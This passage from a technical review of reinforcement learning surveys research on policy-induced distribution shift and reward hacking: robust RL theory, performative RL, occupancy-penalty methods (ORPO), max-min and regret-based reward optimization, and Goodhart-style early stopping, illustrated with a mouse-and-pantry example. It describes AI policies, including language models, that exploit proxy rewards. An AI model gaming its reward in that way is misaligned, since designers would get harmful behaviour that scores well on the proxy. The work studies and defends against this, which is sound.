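| Training in the Frozen T-Maze | Result on the ice |
|---|---|
| PPO | Rises at first, then falls as the agent settles on its routes |
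| DQN, buffer of 100,000 experiences | Stays optimal long after the agent has settled |
| DQN, buffer of 10,000 experiences | Falls |
| DQN, buffer of 10,000, with 10% exploration throughout | Stays good |
| PPO, with random actions replacing 20% of the agent's own | Does not fall |

A large buffer still contains episodes from when the agent wandered between the paths, while a small one soon holds only episodes of its latest routine. Random actions also keep the agent from following the same route every time. Changing the wall color would not have this effect, because the agent could create the same link between path and signal in mazes of any color.

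Random actions weren't always enough. In another maze, Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. During training it always starts near the key, so it nearly always has the key by the time it approaches the door. In the test it starts near the door without the key, and agents that have learned to ignore whether they have the key go straight to the door. Neither exploration nor random actions fixed this.

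*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives figures for a similar version of the maze that suggest why. Even an agent that moves at random has the key in 83.2% of its visits to the cell next to the door. For an agent that chooses the best action 80% of the time, the share is 99.7%. Noise therefore produces very few examples of an agent near the door without the key. Starting some training episodes in that state would produce as many as the designer wanted, though Suau and colleagues did not test this.

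The later paper examines a partial remedy inside the learning algorithm. Many methods weight each experience by its advantage, which is the return expected after an action minus the average return expected in that situation. Suau proves that if the agent ignores part of the state, the advantage becomes

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

where Q(s, a) is the expected return after action a in state s, and Q̃ is the average expected return over all other state-action pairs with the same features. P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the share of this particular pair among all pairs with those features. Common experiences therefore get less weight and rare ones more.

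In Key2Door, the advantage of stepping to the door with the key falls from 0.305 under the random policy to 0.006 when the agent chooses the best action 90% of the time. The advantage of stepping to the door without the key falls from −0.695 to −0.994. PPO agents trained on advantages did well in the altered versions of all three test mazes, while agents trained on the expected return alone did badly.

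This seems to contradict the earlier result, because PPO normally uses advantages. Suau suspects the cause is a common programming choice that rescales the advantages in each batch of experience, which removes the extra weight on rare cases. Adding this rescaling made the agents fail in the altered Key2Door maze. But all three mazes are tiny and designed to reveal the problem, and Suau draws no conclusion about more complex tasks.

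These failures are related to the pantry problem, but the ice and the new starting cell put agents into states that a clumsier policy would have reached, and that they may well have visited early in training. Only a more skillful policy is likely to reach the pantry. A large replay buffer preserves old experience, but it contains nothing about a room that no mouse has entered. Weighting experiences by their advantages can't help either, because there is no experience of the room to weight more heavily.

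### Robust learning without a free choice of starting state

Robust planning by value iteration over the full state space gives an action for every state, visited or not, but it needs transition probabilities for all of them. A learner that can gather data only by acting in the training environment may lack these probabilities for the states that matter most.

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove that this can make robust learning impossible. Their example has a good state, with a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, with a reward of 0. In training, the agent starts in the good state and always stays there. One of two actions in the bad state is more likely to lead back to the good state, but the agent can't learn which because it never visits the bad state. The uncertainty set allows a total variation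 distance of ρ from the training dynamics, so the adversary can send the agent to the bad state with probability ρ.

Suppose the better action leads back with probability 0.9, the worse one with probability 0.5, and ρ is 0.1. In a three-step episode, planning to use the worse action lowers the worst-case return by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.04. The learner could not find out which action is better even from a million training episodes in the good state. Lu and colleagues prove that, for episodes of H steps, any algorithm's total worst-case shortfall over K episodes grows in proportion to ρHK in at least one of two such problems.

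A simulator that can start in the bad state removes the difficulty, since the learner can try each action there a few dozen times. The theorem therefore supports choosing starting states, but it also shows how much depends on being able to choose them. Reaching the bad state very rarely in training is little better than never reaching it, because if the agent gets there with probability 2⁻ᴴ, the learner needs exponentially many episodes. The same difficulty arises with the weak mouse at the pantry wall, which gets in with probability 2⁻¹⁰.

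Lu and colleagues can guarantee efficient learning if they assume that the lowest value of any state is zero, even under the best robust policy. For example, a robot at the bottom of the stairs might be unable to earn any more reward. The adversary then does the most harm by sending the agent to such a state, where the agent's choice of action makes no difference. The learner doesn't need data from there. Lu and colleagues prove that the problem becomes equivalent to one in which the adversary can only change the probabilities of next states that also occur in training. With S states and A actions, their algorithm then needs about

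min{H, 1/ρ} × H²SA / ε²

samples to come within ε of the best worst-case return, apart from constants and logarithms. A revision of July 2026 applies the result to a warehouse in which failure leads to an emergency state that the system can't leave.

This assumption doesn't fit the pantry, where what the mouse does next still matters. Adding a hopeless state to the model wouldn't help either, because the adversary would send the agent there instead. The policy would then prepare for that danger without learning how to behave in the pantry.

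*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures the difficulty with a "supremal visitation ratio", roughly the largest factor by which a state can become more common when the dynamics change from those in training to others in the set. The paper proves that the data needed must grow with this ratio, and that learning can become exponentially hard if the ratio has no limit. Its theory covers changes in the dynamics, not the policy, but a similar ratio describes the pantry, which the strong mouse enters more than 900 times as often as the weak one.

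Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, argue that this difficulty is specific to total variation sets. They give bounds that need no coverage assumption for chi-squared and Kullback-Leibler sets, which can't introduce new next states. But the Kullback-Leibler bound contains a factor of exp(2H²), where H is the number of steps in an episode, and this factor is about 66 million for three-step episodes.

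The chi-squared bound grows only polynomially with H, which seems unlikely to hold in general. Suppose a mouse faces up to 60 forks in a row. At each one, the training dynamics send it toward danger with probability 1/2 and to safety otherwise. If it takes the dangerous turn every time, it then has to choose between two levers, one of which saves it. In training, it reaches the levers about once in 10¹⁸ episodes. A chi-squared adversary with a radius of 1 can make the dangerous turn certain at every fork, so the worst-case return depends on choosing the right lever. No algorithm can learn which lever is right from a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with the number of forks, so Ghosh and colleagues' bound must need a further condition, such as a limit on the visitation ratio.

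Newer methods extend robust learning to problems too large for a table of states, but they still need coverage. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) adds an assumption for total variation sets and states that the data requirement can be exponentially large without it. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) studies several agents that learn together. Its bound has separate terms for the difficulty of exploring and the mismatch between training and worst-case dynamics, so exploring the training environment better doesn't remove the mismatch term.

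### More caution after some actions than others

A designer might also give the adversary more freedom after actions that lead to unfamiliar states. Ni and Lai (2024), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study uncertainty sets that allow this, because each state-action pair has its own budget κ(s, a). The adversary can make a next state at most κ(s, a) times as likely as it is in the nominal model.

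Ni and Lai combine these sets with conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. If the budget is the same everywhere, the adversary's only effect is to make this fraction smaller. With α at 10% and a budget of 2, the agent has to plan for the average of the worst 5%. If the budget varies with the action, no single fraction captures its effect, so they define a new risk measure and a form of value iteration for it.

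In the maze, a designer could set the budget to 1 for walking and 5 for biting. If biting has a 1% chance of bringing down the ceiling in the nominal model, the mouse would plan for a chance of up to 5%. This could discourage it from biting walls, which would also keep it out of the pantry. But no budget lets the adversary add a new next state or change the reward. And because the designer chooses the budget for each action, the budgets help only if the designer already distrusts biting.

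### When the environment reacts to the policy

So far, the maze has followed the same rules no matter how the mouse behaved. A real household might set traps once it noticed the mouse's habits. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) introduced a framework for such cases, in which the environment's transition probabilities P_π and rewards r_π depend on the deployed policy π. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it produces.

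Suppose a mouse raids the kitchen on a fraction q of nights and eats cellar crumbs worth 0.4 on the others. The household sets more traps the more often the mouse raids, so a raid is worth 1 − q. A designer who retrains the mouse after each change in the household's behavior may never reach a stable policy. If the mouse never raids, a raid is worth 1, so retraining makes it raid every night. A raid is then worth 0, less than the crumbs, so the next retraining makes it stop.

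Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the objective includes a suitable penalty and the environment doesn't react too strongly. A common penalty is a constant times half the sum of the squared occupancies, which discourages the policy from spending all its time in one place. With this penalty applied to the two shares of nights and a constant of 1, q goes from 0 to 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, then settles at about 0.53. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) proves a similar result for environments that adapt slowly, as a household might.

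Even a stable policy may not be the best one. Without the penalty, the mouse's stable policy is to raid on 60% of nights, at which point a raid and a night in the cellar are each worth 0.4. A mouse that anticipated the household's reaction would raid on only 30% of nights and average 0.49. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier work aimed only for stable policies, and tries to find the optimal one instead. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the requirement that the environment react weakly, and finds that a mixture of the policies from successive rounds can still reach a local form of stability.

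This kind of retraining corrects a policy only after the environment has reacted to it, so the mouse meets the first traps unprepared. Randomization could prepare the mouse if the designer could simulate the household, with the traps as part of the state and the household's temperament as one more feature to vary between levels. But that would require a good model of how people respond to behavior they haven't seen yet, which is much harder to obtain than a range of friction values.

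### A test with hidden rooms

A suitable experiment would use a simulated building with, say, 50 hidden rooms. Opening each room would take 2 to 30 correct actions in a row, and the intended behavior inside would differ from what a likely proxy goal favors. The people training the agents would not know about the rooms. The experiment would compare ordinary domain randomization, exploratory starts with a strong explorer, and a regret-based teacher that can edit the starting state, with the same total computing time for each.

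Afterwards, the agents would practice opening locks in a separate workshop with nothing behind the doors, then return to the original building without further training there. Because the building would be unchanged, any new states they reached would come from their greater skill. The experimenters would record how each agent behaved in each room and whether its training had included that room.

If agents with exploratory starts behaved as intended even behind the longest locks, wider randomization would be a practical way to handle policy-induced shift, at least in simulators with a correct reward. If they behaved as intended only behind locks the explorer had opened, randomization would not protect against states the search had missed. A comparison group should start some training episodes in each hidden room. If that group also behaved badly, finding the rooms would not be the main obstacle,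 and the experimenters would need to examine how the agents generalize or how many starting states they can learn from.

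## Keeping a policy near the states where its reward can be trusted

A designer who can't find every state where the reward is wrong can still notice when a policy starts to spend its time in different states. Methods that act on the policy instead of the environment rely on this. Suppose the reward tracks the intended goal in the states that a base policy visits. A new policy that spends its time in much the same way will seldom encounter reward errors elsewhere, so it can't lose much to them, even if the designer doesn't know where they are.

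A designer can also train the policy against the least favorable reward that fits the evidence. For one natural set of rewards, the two approaches lead to almost the same formula.

### What makes a proxy reasonable

Designers usually choose a proxy reward because it tracks the intended reward in the behavior they have in mind. An engineer who rewards high average speed is picturing ordinary drivers, among whom faster traffic means shorter commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues formalize this by measuring the correlation r between the proxy R̃ and the intended reward R over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits, weighted by occupancy. If r is positive, R̃ is an r-correlated proxy. The two rewards can still differ by any amount in states that the base policy never visits.

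A reward learned from human ratings can also qualify. If its mean squared error on the base policy's states is at most ε times the variance of the intended reward on those states, its correlation with the intended reward there is at least 1 − ε.

In this framework, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less intended reward than the base policy. The base policy is a natural threshold because the designer could have kept it. But if the base policy drives badly, a policy that games the speed measure might still earn more intended reward, and so not count as reward hacking.

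Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in five tasks. Three were Pan and colleagues' traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators, where the base policies imitated, respectively, human driving, a mix of real and hand-written pandemic strategies, and a standard insulin controller. The fourth was a small world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and the fifth was training a language model on learned ratings. In every task the proxy correlated with the true reward on the base policy's states. When they optimized the proxy alone, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below the base policy's.

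### A guarantee that weakens with distance

Let π₀ be the base policy, and measure a new policy's gain over π₀ in each reward as the change in average reward per step, divided by that reward's standard deviation under π₀. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

intended gain ≥ (1 / r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

where

χ² = Σ (d(π)(s, a) − d(π₀)(s, a))² / d(π₀)(s, a)

This is the chi-squared distance used in robust planning, applied to occupancies instead of transition probabilities. If a policy spends all its time in situations that account for half of the base policy's time, and keeps their relative proportions the same, the divergence is 1. If those situations account for only a fifth of the base policy's time, the divergence is 4.

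The proof splits the proxy, in standardized units, into r times the intended reward plus a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². A shift in occupancy can raise the remainder's mean by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). Any further gain in the proxy must come from the intended reward, and dividing that further gain by r gives the bound.

Take a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation. At a divergence of 1, the policy is certain to gain at least

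(1 / 0.8) × (1 − 0.6 × 1) = 0.5

standard deviations of intended reward. At a divergence of 4, the bound is

(1 / 0.8) × (1 − 0.6 × 2) = −0.25

so the same proxy gain could now hide a loss. Distance isn't always a bad sign, because a policy at divergence 4 could have a proxy gain of up to 2, which would guarantee an intended gain of 1. The policy has to earn enough proxy reward to justify the distance.

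This suggests training the policy to maximize the proxy reward minus a penalty of σ√(1 − r²) × √χ², where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. A proxy more strongly correlated with the true reward needs a weaker penalty, since √(1 − r²) falls from 0.6 at r = 0.8 to 0.14 at r = 0.99.

The base policy has a bound of exactly 0, so in theory the designer never has to accept a policy with a negative bound. However, for every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where no policy has a bound above 0, even though some policy improves both rewards. They also construct one where maximizing the bound leads to the best possible policy.

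### The pantry again

A proxy can correlate highly with the intended reward and still be disastrously wrong in a rare state. The weak mouse from the earlier example gets into the pantry about once in 1,000 episodes, and the pantry still gives 2 under the proxy and −10 under the intended reward. Suppose each of its other episodes now gives either 0 or 2, with equal probability, and the two rewards always agree on which. If we treat each episode's outcome as a single state, the correlation between the two rewards is about 0.94.

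The strong mouse gets in 90% of the time. Its proxy gain is 0.9 and its divergence from the weak mouse is about 836, so the bound allows for a loss of up to 10.6 in intended reward; the actual loss is 9.9. The penalty for getting into the pantry more often is about 11 times the proxy gain, so the mouse has no reason to try. It can still improve at its ordinary task. If it raises the share of good ordinary episodes from a half to three quarters, the divergence is only 0.25, and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.36 in intended reward, compared with an actual gain of 0.5.

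This protection depends on measuring the correlation accurately. If the weak mouse never gets in during the sample, the two rewards agree throughout, so the measured correlation is 1 and the formula sets the penalty to zero, which removes the protection.

### Small changes that add up

Developers of language models already penalize a new policy for departing from a base policy, usually by measuring the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in each state the new policy visits. This is easy to compute, but a small change in actions can lead to a large change in states over many steps. In the diabetes simulator, for example, Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that usually gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy but leads to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

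A simpler case shows how the two measures can differ. A mouse starts in the cellar and at each step has a 1% chance of moving to the kitchen, where it stays. With γ = 0.99, it spends about half its discounted time in the kitchen. If the chance is 2%, it spends about two thirds of its discounted time there. With a longer horizon, γ = 0.999, chances of 0.1% and 0.2% give about the same two shares.

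| Measure of the change | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in the kitchen | 50% to 66% | 50% to 67% |
| Average divergence in action probabilities | 0.0013 | 0.00013 |
| Chi-squared divergence in occupancy | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The mouse's time shifts just as much over the longer horizon, but the penalty on its actions is ten times smaller. If the proxy overvalues the kitchen, a long enough horizon makes any fixed penalty of this kind too weak. Laidlaw and colleagues prove more generally that for any standard divergence between action probabilities, however the penalty grows with it, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalized score and lowers the intended reward.

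The two kinds of divergence are equal, however, for chatbots that give a single answer, because the prompt doesn't depend on the policy and the answer is the only action. That may explain why the usual penalty has worked well for these chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ once language models train on long conversations or use tools.

The choice of penalty also matters. A Kullback-Leibler penalty takes the ratio of the strong mouse's pantry visits to the weak mouse's and uses its logarithm, about 6.8. A chi-squared penalty uses the ratio itself, so rare states weigh far more.

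### Training with the penalty

Nobody can calculate the occupancies exactly in a large task. The method of Laidlaw and colleagues, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), estimates them as it goes:

1. Run the current policy and the base policy, and record the state-action pairs that each one visits.
2. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the two sets apart. With perfect training, its output is the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancies.
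3. At each pair, subtract from the proxy reward a penalty that grows with this ratio.
4. Update the policy on the adjusted rewards and repeat.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Both penalties use the chi-squared formula, and higher numbers are better throughout.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
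| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, penalty on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy without a penalty seriously harmed performance in every task. The occupancy penalty prevented this and improved on the base policy in all four tasks, while the penalty on action probabilities failed to improve on it in two. In the tomato world, the penalized policy beat one trained on the true reward, so the true-reward row isn't a strict upper limit.

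In the language-model task, where the two penalties coincide, the chi-squared version scored 16.94, the Kullback-Leibler version 16.81, and the base policy 16.37. The difference in reliability was more important. Each of the five chi-squared models won between 52% and 54% of comparisons against the base policy's answers, but one of the Kullback-Leibler models won only 12%.

These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. For each penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a designer couldn't observe in practice. Performance depends heavily on the strength chosen. In traffic control, a quarter of the best strength gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. In the glucose task, five times the best strength gave −113.3, well below the base policy. In theory, a penalty that is too strong should leave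 the base policy in place, so the practical algorithm has weaknesses that the theorem doesn't cover.

### The worst reward that fits the evidence

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but let an adversary choose the intended reward. Their objective is

max over π of [min over R in C of J(π, R)]

where J(π, R) is the average reward per step, weighted by occupancy, and C contains every reward that has correlation r with the proxy on the base policy's states, with a fixed mean and standard deviation there. The form is the same as in robust planning, with rewards in place of dynamics. The set isn't rectangular, because an adversary who lowers the reward in one state has to adjust it elsewhere to preserve the correlation.

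The inner problem nevertheless has an exact solution. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the worst possible intended gain is

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the new formula gives 0.8 at a divergence of 1 and 0.8 − 0.6 × √3 = −0.24 at a divergence of 4. The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues gave 0.5 and −0.25. The new formula is tighter because it accounts for the part of the shift in occupancy that raised the proxy, and only the rest can exploit the proxy's errors. At a divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 1 requires the whole shift, so none is left to exploit those errors. For the strong mouse, the formula gives a loss of 9.9, which is exactly the actual loss.

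However, the correlation restricts the adversary only in states that the base policy visits. Liu and colleagues point out that in all other states the worst reward has no lower limit, so a policy with any chance of reaching one has a worst-case return of minus infinity. If the base mouse never enters the pantry, the method can only keep the new mouse out, without estimating how dangerous the pantry is.

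Liu and colleagues found that in traffic control, the ORPO policies spent about 0.04% of their time in state-action pairs that the base policy hadn't visited. They attribute this to the discriminator, which gets too few updates to recognize unfamiliar pairs reliably. Training the discriminator more roughly halved the share, and their own method reduced it to zero. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, they detected no unfamiliar pairs under any policy, but they suspect that the discriminator may have missed some.

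### What pessimism bought

To compare the methods, Liu and colleagues measured the true reward and the worst case over the set C. They left unfamiliar states out of the worst case because including them would have made some scores infinite. The worst-case scores are in standardized units, with the base policy at 0.

| Task | Base policy, true reward | ORPO, true reward | Max-min, true reward | ORPO, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
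|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min policies had better worst cases than ORPO in all five tasks, by very large margins in two. They earned less true reward than ORPO in three tasks, which is a normal tradeoff for protection against the worst case. But all of their worst-case scores are negative, so the base policy would have been a better choice by the method's own criterion. Training therefore didn't find the best solution to the max-min problem.

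The max-min policy's advantage in the tomato world also depends on how bad an unfamiliar state could be. An ORPO policy with a better-trained discriminator had a worst case of −1.09, compared with −1.37 for max-min, but spent about three times as much time in unfamiliar states. The max-min policy is better only if the reward in those states could be lower than about −13,500 standard deviations.

Restricting the adversary to plausible rewards is one way to reduce excessive pessimism. A second version of the method treats the intended reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, and lets the adversary choose the weights. This version earned a higher true reward than plain max-min in both tasks where the researchers tried it, scoring −675 in traffic and −9.90 in the pandemic. Its worst case over such sums was also positive in both tasks.

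The adversary's weights can also help a designer find flaws in the proxy. In the pandemic task, where the proxy leaves out political cost, the adversary put heavy weight on that feature when it attacked the ORPO policy. This was possible only because the researchers had included political cost in the adversary's list of features. When the list contained features missing from training, the second version's worst cases became slightly negative.

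Both methods need a value for r. Liu and colleagues object that ORPO's experiments used the true reward to set the penalty, and they instead chose the r that gave the best worst-case score. Their choice doesn't require the true reward, but raising r, the assumed correlation, also shrinks the set of rewards considered, which can improve the worst-case score without making the policy any safer.

The choice of value is risky. In traffic control, seven of the nine values tested produced policies with less true reward than the base policy, which is reward hacking by the definition above. In the tomato world, four of nine did.

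A designer could instead estimate r from a sample in which people have judged the intended reward. With 100 judged pairs and a measured correlation of 0.8, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86, and Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end. Using the lower end allows for sampling error, but it doesn't help with a pantry that never appears in the sample.

### Hedging against regret

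Worst-case training can be overcautious because it focuses on rewards under which no policy could do well, just as it favored such levels in mazes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) instead minimizes the policy's largest regret over all plausible rewards. The regret for each reward is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for that reward.

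Their setting is a language model that trains on learned scores. For each prompt, the plausible rewards are those whose differences from the learned scores add up to at most a budget δ over all possible answers. If the model gives answer i, with learned score cᵢ, with probability πᵢ, its largest regret is

δ + max over i of (cᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢcᵢ

The adversary does the most damage by using its whole budget on one high-scoring answer that the model rarely gives.

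Suppose two answers have scores of 1 and 0.8, and the budget is 0.5. Maximizing the worst-case reward leads the model to give each answer half the time, regardless of their scores. Minimizing the largest regret leads it to give the better-scoring answer 70% of the time. Its regret is then at most 0.21, compared with 0.35 for the even split and 0.30 for always giving the top answer. A smaller budget makes the model rely more on the scores, and a larger one moves it toward an even split.

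In the algorithm, this becomes a bonus added to the ordinary reward. On a held-out reward that stood in for true quality, the method peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard training methods. Worst-case training, which is pessimistic about the reward, reached only 0.79, so on this benchmark it did worse than training with no protection.

The theory assumes that the model can choose its answer probabilities separately for each prompt, and that the scores' total error stays within the budget. The second assumption fits a reward model that is slightly wrong in many places better than one that is badly wrong in a rare place.

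The method also doesn't distinguish between familiar and unfamiliar options. Suppose a mouse can enter the pantry, for a proxy reward of 2, or stay out, for a reward of 1. The proxy overrates the pantry by 12, so the budget must be at least 12 to include the true reward. With a budget of 12, the policy that minimizes the largest possible regret enters the pantry 54% of the time, for an average intended reward of about −5. Hedging makes sense when it's unclear which option is better, but it doesn't keep a policy away from an option that could be ruinous.

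### Stopping before the proxy turns

A high peak in the true reward is useful only if training stops there. A fall in the true reward while the proxy keeps rising is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable when people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation.

Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its occupancies. In a given environment, the possible points form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy's return under that reward depends only on how far its point lies in that direction. Training on a proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then along the face in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest.

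If the proxy reward rises fastest due north and the intended reward rises fastest 30° west of north, each step north gains 1 unit of proxy reward and 0.87 of intended reward. Then a wall forces the path to head 70° east of north. Each step still gains 0.34 of proxy reward, so training continues, but the step also loses 0.17 of intended reward.

Karwowski and colleagues use the same geometry to derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward. If the designer knows only that the true reward lies within 30° of the proxy, any step within 60° of the proxy's direction cannot lower the true reward. They also prove that the steepest path keeps turning further away from the proxy, so once one step exceeds the limit, later ones will too.

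The reasoning assumes that training roughly follows the steepest path and that the designer can bound the angle. Assuming such a bound is stronger than assuming a correlation on the base policy's states, because the angle depends on rewards throughout the environment. A designer who has never thought of the pantry has no basis for estimating the angle.

Stopping early can also waste progress. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 experiments that Karwowski and colleagues ran in small grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. In the rest, stopping early would have lost reward or made no difference.

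### The price of staying close

The most serious objection to these safeguards is that they restrict useful new behavior as well as harmful new behavior. Suppose another wall, as hard to get through as the pantry's, hides a storeroom full of cheese that nobody wants. A mouse that learns to get in 90% of the time has the same divergence of 836 as the mouse in the pantry. If the base policy never gets in, the bound can't reflect any benefit from the discovery, as Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge. Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to keeping language models close to a reference policy, which they think can suppress valuable improvements.

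The experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues give a rough idea of how much improvement is lost by keeping a policy near the base policy. Training on the true reward shows how much improvement over the base policy was available. With the state-action occupancy penalty, training on the proxy achieved about 84% of that improvement in traffic control and 86% in the glucose task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The penalty isn't responsible for the whole shortfall in the pandemic task, because the proxy there contains no information about political cost.

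The results also depend on the base policy. A policy with a positive bound improves on the base policy, so it will be close to the best possible if the base policy already is, but it may still be poor if the base policy is poor. A designer could make the base policy act more randomly so that it visits more states, but it would then perform worse, and the proxy would have to track the intended reward in the extra states too. For a task that nobody has done before, there may be no suitable base policy.

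One option is to improve the proxy, since a proxy that correlates better with the true reward needs a weaker penalty. Another, from Wang and colleagues, is to change the reward signal instead of penalizing the policy for moving away from the reference policy. Their results are encouraging for ordinary errors in learned scores, but the pantry calculation suggests that rare disasters still call for separate caution.

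A designer could also move the base policy forward in stages. Going straight from a success rate of 0.5 per bite to 0.99 gives a divergence of 836. Stopping at 0.7 and 0.9 on the way gives three steps with divergences of 0.8, 3.7 and 1.4.

At each stop, people check the intended reward in the states the current mouse visits. By the first stop, the mouse gets into the pantry often enough to lower the correlation between the two rewards from 0.94 to 0.32. This drop is a clear warning, and adding a penalty in response would keep the next mouse from going further. If the room were the harmless storeroom, the correlation would stay high and training could continue. Training in stages can therefore separate useful new states from harmful ones, provided people can judge them correctly and a few visits don't do irreparable damage.

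An experiment in the building with hidden rooms could test whether this drawback is acceptable, if half the rooms were useful and half harmful. The experimenters would set the penalty from a sample of judged states, without looking at the true reward, and would try base policies ranging from clumsy to expert. They would record how much of the available gain each agent got from the useful rooms and how often it entered the harmful ones. If staged training captured most of the gain and agents seldom entered harmful rooms, even with a mediocre base policy, the drawback would be easy to justify. If every penalty strong enough to keep agents out of the harmful rooms also kept them out of the useful ones, the method would suit only tasks where the base policy is already nearly good enough.
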